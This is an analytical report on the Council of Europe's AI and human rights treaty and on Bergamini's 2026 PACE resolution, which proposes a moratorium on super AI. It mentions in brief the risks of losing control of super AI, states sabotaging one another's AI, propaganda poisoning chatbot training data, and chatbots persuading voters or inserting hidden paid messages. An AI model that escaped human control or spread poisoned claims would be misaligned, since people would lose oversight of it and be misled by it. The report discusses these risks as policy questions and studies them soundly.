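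Article 14 requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies to people whose human rights AI has violated, so far as the states' international obligations require them. These people must receive enough information to contest a decision that a system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and, where appropriate, notice that a person is dealing with an AI system. Many of these duties apply only where a system significantly affects human rights, and states judge what counts as significant.

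These provisions suit cases where an algorithm wrongly denies someone a benefit. They are less suited to the damage to public debate that Bergamini wrote about, because it often has no individual victim who can bring a complaint, and people who never learn that a campaign has targeted them are unlikely to contest it.

The treaty divides the work of the oversight body Bergamini proposed between national supervisors and an international conference. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one supervisor that acts independently and impartially and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The supervisor can be an existing body, and the drafters allow it to be part of a government department. The Assembly's amendment would have guaranteed supervisors the power to investigate and to act on complaints.

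Under Article 23, the Conference of the Parties consists of representatives of the governments that have joined. It can discuss problems, interpret the treaty and make recommendations, none of them binding. Article 24 obliges each party to report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. Governments will therefore largely be reviewing one another. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who was disappointed with the treaty, still thought the conference could do a lot. He pointed out that similar committees had helped turn the organisation's conventions on data protection and cybercrime into global benchmarks.

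The treaty barely addresses corporate concentration, the strongest part of Bergamini's argument, and does less about it than about her other demands. The drafters state that the treaty "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI. No article deals with a company's market share, its hold over data or the dependence of public institutions on its services. The explanatory report suggests that governments consider "power asymmetries" when they assess risks, but it isn't binding.

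### The dispute over private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 obliges a party to the treaty only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures".

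According to Ævarsdóttir, the December 2023 draft still contained an option, which she supported, that treated public and private bodies alike, but some states would not accept it. Other versions let governments approach the private sector gradually or opt out of covering it. She could have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because the treaty would still have covered companies by default. The final version has no default, and she calls it "à la carte".

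According to CAIDP, the official reason for the two routes is that legal systems differ around the world. Campaigners thought the United States was an important part of the problem. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, they argued that a government worried about its domestic law should take an exception for itself rather than ask all the others to give up safeguards. In return for the compromise, the negotiators got a treaty that could reach the home country of many of the companies that concerned Bergamini, provided that the United States ratifies it and takes the obligation seriously.

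Critics thought the compromise conceded too much. In Opinion 303, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called the arrangement "a significant loophole" and recalled Bergamini's resolution, in which it had sought democratic oversight of private actors. The European network of national human rights institutions warned of an "important protection gap". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) makes a related point about legal certainty, which is especially important because companies develop and deploy so much of the technology.

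The declarations made so far show how far apart governments can be. The Overheid.nl Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, contains three:

- Norway will apply the main obligations to private actors.
- The EU will apply them to companies that market or use AI in the EU, and will do so through its AI Act of 2024. Since the act was already law, the declaration itself gives companies few new duties, if any.
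- Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". It doesn't name any.

The wording of Ukraine's declaration supports the critics. The drafters wanted declarations to provide certainty, but a company in Kyiv could not learn its obligations from this one. The explanatory report also allows "voluntary measures" as a way to address risks in the private sector, so governments may be able to satisfy the treaty partly with the kind of voluntary commitments that Bergamini had judged inadequate.

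A party cannot use this freedom to reduce its other human rights obligations, which under the European Convention on Human Rights already include some duty to protect people from abuse by companies. It must also report on what it has done about the private sector. The drafters expect governments that choose the weaker route to develop their approach over time, and Ævarsdóttir hopes reporting and peer pressure will push them to do so.

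### National security and defence

Governments don't have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security, whether an agency or a company carries them out. Such activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. The drafters took that exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit.

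They say more about the limits of the security exemption than about the reasons for it. They note that human rights treaties still apply, so surveillance must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The treaty still covers civilian uses of systems that also have security uses, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

Ævarsdóttir sees no need for a blanket exemption if, as the drafters reasoned, human rights law already covers national security and permits proportionate restrictions. She also noticed that governments must report on how they deal with companies but not on what they do under the security exemption. The Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations added that the treaty creates no new rights, so governments would have given up little by including security. The Assembly proposed to let states restrict the treaty only where necessary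 for security or defence.

This gap is serious because a government that built the kind of surveillance system Bergamini feared would very likely call it national security. The European Convention on Human Rights would still bind the Council of Europe's members, but not the non-European countries that have signed the AI treaty.

### Signatures, ratifications and Italy

The treaty is not in force, according to official records available up to the end of June 2026. States that sign it show support but are not bound by it until they ratify it. Under Article 30, the treaty enters into force a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states.

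Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). This counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Four more ratifications are needed.

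Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It is the latest signatory listed in the Overheid.nl Treaty Database, which recorded the signature on 29 June. The signatories are the EU, 15 of the Council's 46 member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and five non-member countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

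Neither Italy, Bergamini's country, nor any other EU country has signed separately. The EU negotiated on the basis that the treaty was likely to affect its common rules, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. The EU's ratification covers Italian territory for matters within the EU's powers. Italy therefore takes part through the EU and does not count towards the three member states. Unless EU countries join individually, those three must come from outside the EU.

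Some web pages state that the treaty is already in force, but the Dutch records contradict them. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. According to the Dutch records, neither the United Kingdom nor Norway had ratified by June 2026, and France had not signed.

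In her second report, Bergamini repeats the appeal to governments to ratify the treaty. Until enough do, the Conference of the Parties cannot begin its work and no government has to report to it. Companies in the EU must follow the AI Act whether or not the treaty takes effect.

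## The 2026 report and the proposed moratorium on super AI

By 2026, the treaty Bergamini had asked for was open for signature, and ChatGPT, which didn't exist when she wrote her first report, had made AI familiar to almost everyone. In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, Bergamini (2026) revisits much of her first report. She also warns that people could lose control of AI altogether, a danger she had barely mentioned in 2020.

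Her committee held three hearings in 2025. In March it heard Daniel Innerarity, who holds a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute and contributed notes on geopolitics. In June it heard two people from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, one from the French AI developer Mistral, and one from the US data-analysis firm Palantir. In December it heard Francesca Fanucci, a legal adviser who represented non-governmental organisations in the committee that drafted the treaty. Judging by their job titles, none of the six specialised in keeping highly capable AI under control, the problem the proposed moratorium is meant to address. As with Facebook in 2020, Bergamini doesn't report what the companies said.

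The committee approved her draft unanimously on 20 May 2026. The Assembly debated and adopted it on 24 June as Resolution 2662, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (PACE, 2026). The vote was 91 to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to PACE's voting record of the same title.

### What changed between the two reports

Bergamini's main worry in 2020 was algorithms that rank what people have written, but in 2026 she worries as much about generative AI, which produces content. Deepfakes are synthetic images, recordings or videos that imitate a real person. Bergamini cites the hundreds of sexually explicit deepfakes of women that Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, had generated. Campaigns also make "softfakes", flattering synthetic pictures of their own candidates. She fears that people who can't tell what is real will end up believing nothing, and that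 democracy cannot survive without "some degree of shared reality".

She opened the debate by asking members how they knew that what they were seeing was real, according to PACE's *mercredi 24 juin 2026 matin* (2026), the record of the morning sitting. Damien Cottier, a Swiss liberal, gave the example of an AI system that had suggested he quote Alexis de Tocqueville on democracy. He had not been able to find the quotation anywhere.

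Another new concern is poisoned training data. Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, so if propagandists flood the internet with false stories, some will enter the training data and the models may repeat them. Bergamini's example is Portal Kombat, a pro-Russian network that the French authorities identified in February 2024. The mechanism is plausible, but she gives no figure for how often chatbots repeat such material.

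Her election examples are also more recent. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the November 2024 presidential election after what she calls sophisticated digital manipulation, reportedly on TikTok and most probably by a foreign power. She says Russia spent the equivalent of more than 1% of Moldova's GDP on disinformation during the country's parliamentary election of September 2025. These cases are better evidence of foreign interference than anything in her first report. But she doesn't explain what AI contributed to either campaign, and the French government study she cites on Romania is about manipulated algorithms and the use of influencers. Denitsa Sacheva, who spoke for Bergamini's own group, told the Assembly that AI doesn't create these threats but makes manipulation faster, cheaper and more sophisticated, which is a more modest claim and fits the evidence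 better.

Bergamini also pays far more attention to Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Countries that control data centres and models could one day switch off other countries' AI services as a tool of foreign policy. She mentions Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Its US developer, Anthropic, released it only to selected organisations, which put companies and governments without access at a disadvantage.

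Bergamini has become milder on some points. In 2020 the Assembly rejected self-regulation outright, while in the new memorandum she writes only that it "does not seem to be sufficient". In her first report, she insisted that people with democratic legitimacy must set political goals. In the second, she lists Diella, Albania's "AI minister" for public procurement, among the ways AI could help democracy. She doesn't ask who would answer to voters for Diella's decisions, as she surely would have in 2020.

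### What the Assembly asked governments to do

In the resolution, PACE "urges" states to ratify the treaty and calls on them to "ensure" that AI developers, providers and social media platforms are accountable for any harm their services cause. It asks them only to "consider defining clear red lines" for certain technologies and "a moratorium on the development of super AI", so a government could reject a moratorium after considering it and still have done what the Assembly asked.

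The Assembly likewise asks all states to "consider establishing" a multilateral body that would deal only with AI. The body could write common standards and a regulatory framework, and co-ordinate existing organisations' work. The Assembly doesn't propose that the body carry out inspections or impose penalties. Ivan Račan, a Croatian socialist who supported the report, saw this as its main weakness. He pointed out that the leading companies are in the United States and China, where European states have little power to enforce their rules, and he warned that the accountability measures could remain "purely aspirational".

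The wording on military AI is weaker still. States should "engage in a comprehensive reflection on the need to regulate" new AI technologies, including those for national security and defence. This is still notable because the treaty excludes defence entirely. The same sentence also includes a request that governments remove barriers to innovation.

Members added three paragraphs to the committee's draft. PACE's *Protéger la démocratie contre les perturbations causées par l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the list of amendments, shows who proposed them:

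- **Paragraph 17.15**, from Fabian Molina and four others, concerns chatbots that people use as search engines or find built into social media. It asks states to make sure that such tools don't fall into a gap between AI law and platform law.
- **Paragraph 18.4**, from Molina and a slightly different group of four, asks for better co-ordination between the treaty's signatories.
- **Paragraph 19.5**, from Márton Hajdu and 22 others, calls European AI infrastructure essential to the continent's democratic security. It asks states to prevent one-sided dependence on foreign or private providers and to secure fair access for smaller countries.

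Bergamini took a stronger position on corporate power in her speech than the Assembly did in its text. She spoke of "breaking up dangerous concentrations of power", while the Assembly asks for antitrust laws to prevent them from forming.

### How Bergamini arrives at a moratorium

Bergamini's case for the moratorium takes up only three paragraphs of the memorandum. In the first, she argues that a country with general or super AI would be an unprecedented threat to its rivals. That could lead to a stand-off called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back because each can sabotage the others' AI, much as nuclear powers hold back for fear of retaliation. Worse, she writes, people might be unable to control super AI. One possible response would be to follow the model of the nuclear treaties.

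The other two paragraphs describe outside appeals. The AI Red Lines Initiative, launched in September 2025, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A month later, hundreds of public figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

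In the memorandum, Bergamini doesn't say whether she finds the two appeals convincing, and the word "moratorium" appears only in the draft resolution. She also calls rule by a conscious super AI "just a hypothesis" and wants to concentrate on the harm that existing AI causes. One can support a moratorium on something hypothetical, since the point is to act in time, but the memorandum leaves out most of the argument for it.

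The proposal is also vaguer than the appeals it draws on. The Assembly describes super AI as AI that would "surpass human abilities", but doesn't say which abilities, or who would measure them. According to Bergamini, Mythos already seems to outperform humans at finding security flaws. If surpassing humans at one ability is enough, the moratorium would cover models that exist today, but if super AI must surpass them at everything, the moratorium might begin too late to serve its purpose of preventing a loss of control. Her suggestion that super AI might be conscious doesn't clarify the definition, because there is no agreed test for consciousness and an unconscious system could also escape control.

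The Assembly also doesn't explain how anyone would check that states and companies were complying. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because inspectors can count missiles and track enriched uranium, but software is easy to copy, and the same chips can train a weather model or a language model. Very large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could start there. Bergamini doesn't discuss this, or say which nuclear treaty she has in mind, though a ban on tests would be a very different model for AI from a treaty that lets some countries keep their weapons.

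The Assembly sets no duration either, and leaves out the two conditions that the Statement on Superintelligence sets for lifting a ban. In the debate, Regina Bastos, a Portuguese member of Bergamini's group, said that Anthropic itself had called for a pause so that humanity could understand and regulate AI, but she didn't say how long the pause should last. Without an end date or a condition for ending it, a moratorium could lapse within months or become permanent.

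The Assembly addresses the proposed moratorium to the Council of Europe's member and observer states, and addresses its proposal for a world body to all states. The observers include the United States but not China, although the Assembly says that most of the leading work happens in these two countries.

### Whether today's AI is "narrow"

Bergamini repeats the three classes from the 2020 appendix and again puts all current AI in the lowest, as "narrow" systems that perform "specific, limited tasks". She defines general AI as AI that would apply what it has learned to different contexts and match human abilities.

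That no longer fits language models, as Bergamini's own examples show. She writes of people who ask chatbots for voting advice or treat them as romantic partners, and of students who might have AI do their work. In the debate, Ricardo Carvalho, a Portuguese member of her group, said he had prepared his speech with AI's help. These systems still make bad mistakes. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely told him that he had murdered his two sons. But a system with so many uses clearly applies what it has learned to different contexts, which is half of Bergamini's definition of general AI.

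The classification of current AI affects how urgently a moratorium needs to be defined. If all current AI were narrow, super AI would be two stages away and governments could safely leave the details for later. Since the best models can already do a very wide range of tasks, the lack of a threshold is more urgent than the memorandum implies. Bergamini also cites a Stanford University report, which found that AI is outpacing the tests designed to measure it.

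### Whether AI persuades people better than people do

Bergamini also writes that AI "appears to have surpassed" humans in the ability to persuade, citing a May 2025 article in the magazine MIT Technology Review. She refers to a study from Canada and the United States on how chatbots could persuade people to change their vote, and to a warning from the Dutch data protection authority that chatbots gave unreliable and clearly biased voting advice. Marie-Christine Dalloz, a French member, told the Assembly that in a survey during a recent French election, 16% of people and 22% of those aged 18 to 24 relied on chatbots to choose a candidate.

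Bergamini gives no numbers from the article or the study, so a reader can't tell by how much the AI won. She also doesn't say whether it beat ordinary people or skilled campaigners. The Dutch warning is about the quality of the advice, not how persuasive it is.

She also warns that paid messages could be mixed into a chatbot's answers so that users can't tell them from neutral content. She gives no source or example for this. Szymon Hołownia, a Polish liberal, described a related danger in the debate. He expected voters tired of the shouting in politics to ask ChatGPT whom to vote for, while Russian outlets produce thousands of false stories for such models to learn from.

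Hidden and open influence call for different remedies. The Assembly suggests compulsory watermarks to identify AI-generated content. These may help against deepfakes, but they are unlikely to do much about a chatbot that persuades people who already know it is AI.

### Pausing AI and leading in it

In the same resolution, PACE also wants Europe to "take the lead in shaping the development of new AI applications". It asks governments to invest in data centres and chips, streamline regulation and encourage "greater tolerance of controlled risk-taking". Cottier saw a conflict between these aims and the moratorium. He cited the president of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, who wanted a European AI and warned against stifling innovation. Cottier doubted that a moratorium was the best way to get one, but his group supported the report.

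The two aims are compatible in principle, because the moratorium covers only super AI, while the Assembly wants Europe to use its strengths in fields such as quantum computing, green technology and specialised applications. A better tool for reading X-rays, for example, is not a step towards superintelligence. But super AI and specialised applications need the same chips, data centres and researchers, so without a threshold for super AI, nobody can say where permitted development ends.

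Bergamini's geopolitical argument makes the problem harder. If the first country with super AI would threaten all the others, each has a reason to get there first unless it can verify that its rivals have stopped. Europe would give up less than the countries leading in AI, and officials in Washington or Beijing could easily see a European call for a moratorium as an attempt to catch up. Even if they were wrong about the motive, they would want proof that everyone was bound by the same rules.

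### How much support the moratorium has

The 91 votes are weaker evidence of support for a moratorium than they look, because members voted on a resolution of 23 paragraphs and none of the three amendments concerned the moratorium. Bergamini didn't mention the moratorium in her opening speech or in the memorandum's conclusions. It is also missing from the official announcements of the two votes, PACE's *Committee warns of risks but highlights democratic potential of AI* and the Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI but also highlights its democratic potential* (2026).

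Most of the critics in the morning debate objected to the report's outlook. Sir Edward Leigh, a British conservative, denied that AI threatened democracy and compared people who worried about it to the Luddites. He noted that Europe's twentieth-century tyrants had carried out mass surveillance without AI. That is true, but, as Bergamini argues, AI makes surveillance much cheaper. Roland Rino Büchel, a Swiss liberal, feared rules that no one could comply with. Victoria Tiblom, a Swede who spoke for Leigh's group, backed investment in European technology but warned that Europe could regulate itself "into irrelevance".

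José María Sánchez García, a Spanish member of the same group, raised a more serious problem, arguing that controls on disinformation would give governments power over what people may say. The Assembly does propose "mandatory content fact-checking" on social media but, like Bergamini's first report, doesn't say who would decide what is true.

The best argument for a moratorium in the debate was Bastos's, that it would gain time. Lord Griffiths, a British socialist, unintentionally supported it when he recalled that Britain's Online Safety Act had taken five years and that the technology had moved on by the time it became law. But he drew a different lesson, and praised Kristina Kallas, Estonia's education minister, who wanted schools to teach deeper thinking from an earlier age. Estonia's upper secondary schools use a version of ChatGPT that prompts students with questions instead of giving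 quick answers.

Bergamini replied that afternoon. PACE quotes her as saying that the transformation AI brings can alter people's perception of reality and "even change the human being".

No government appears to have responded publicly to the moratorium proposal. The Committee of Ministers has no duty to respond, because Bergamini's 2026 report contained only a resolution. Her earlier report also included a recommendation, which obliged the ministers to reply in 2021. The ministers issued their own recommendation on AI and education in September 2026, but there is no sign that her report prompted it.
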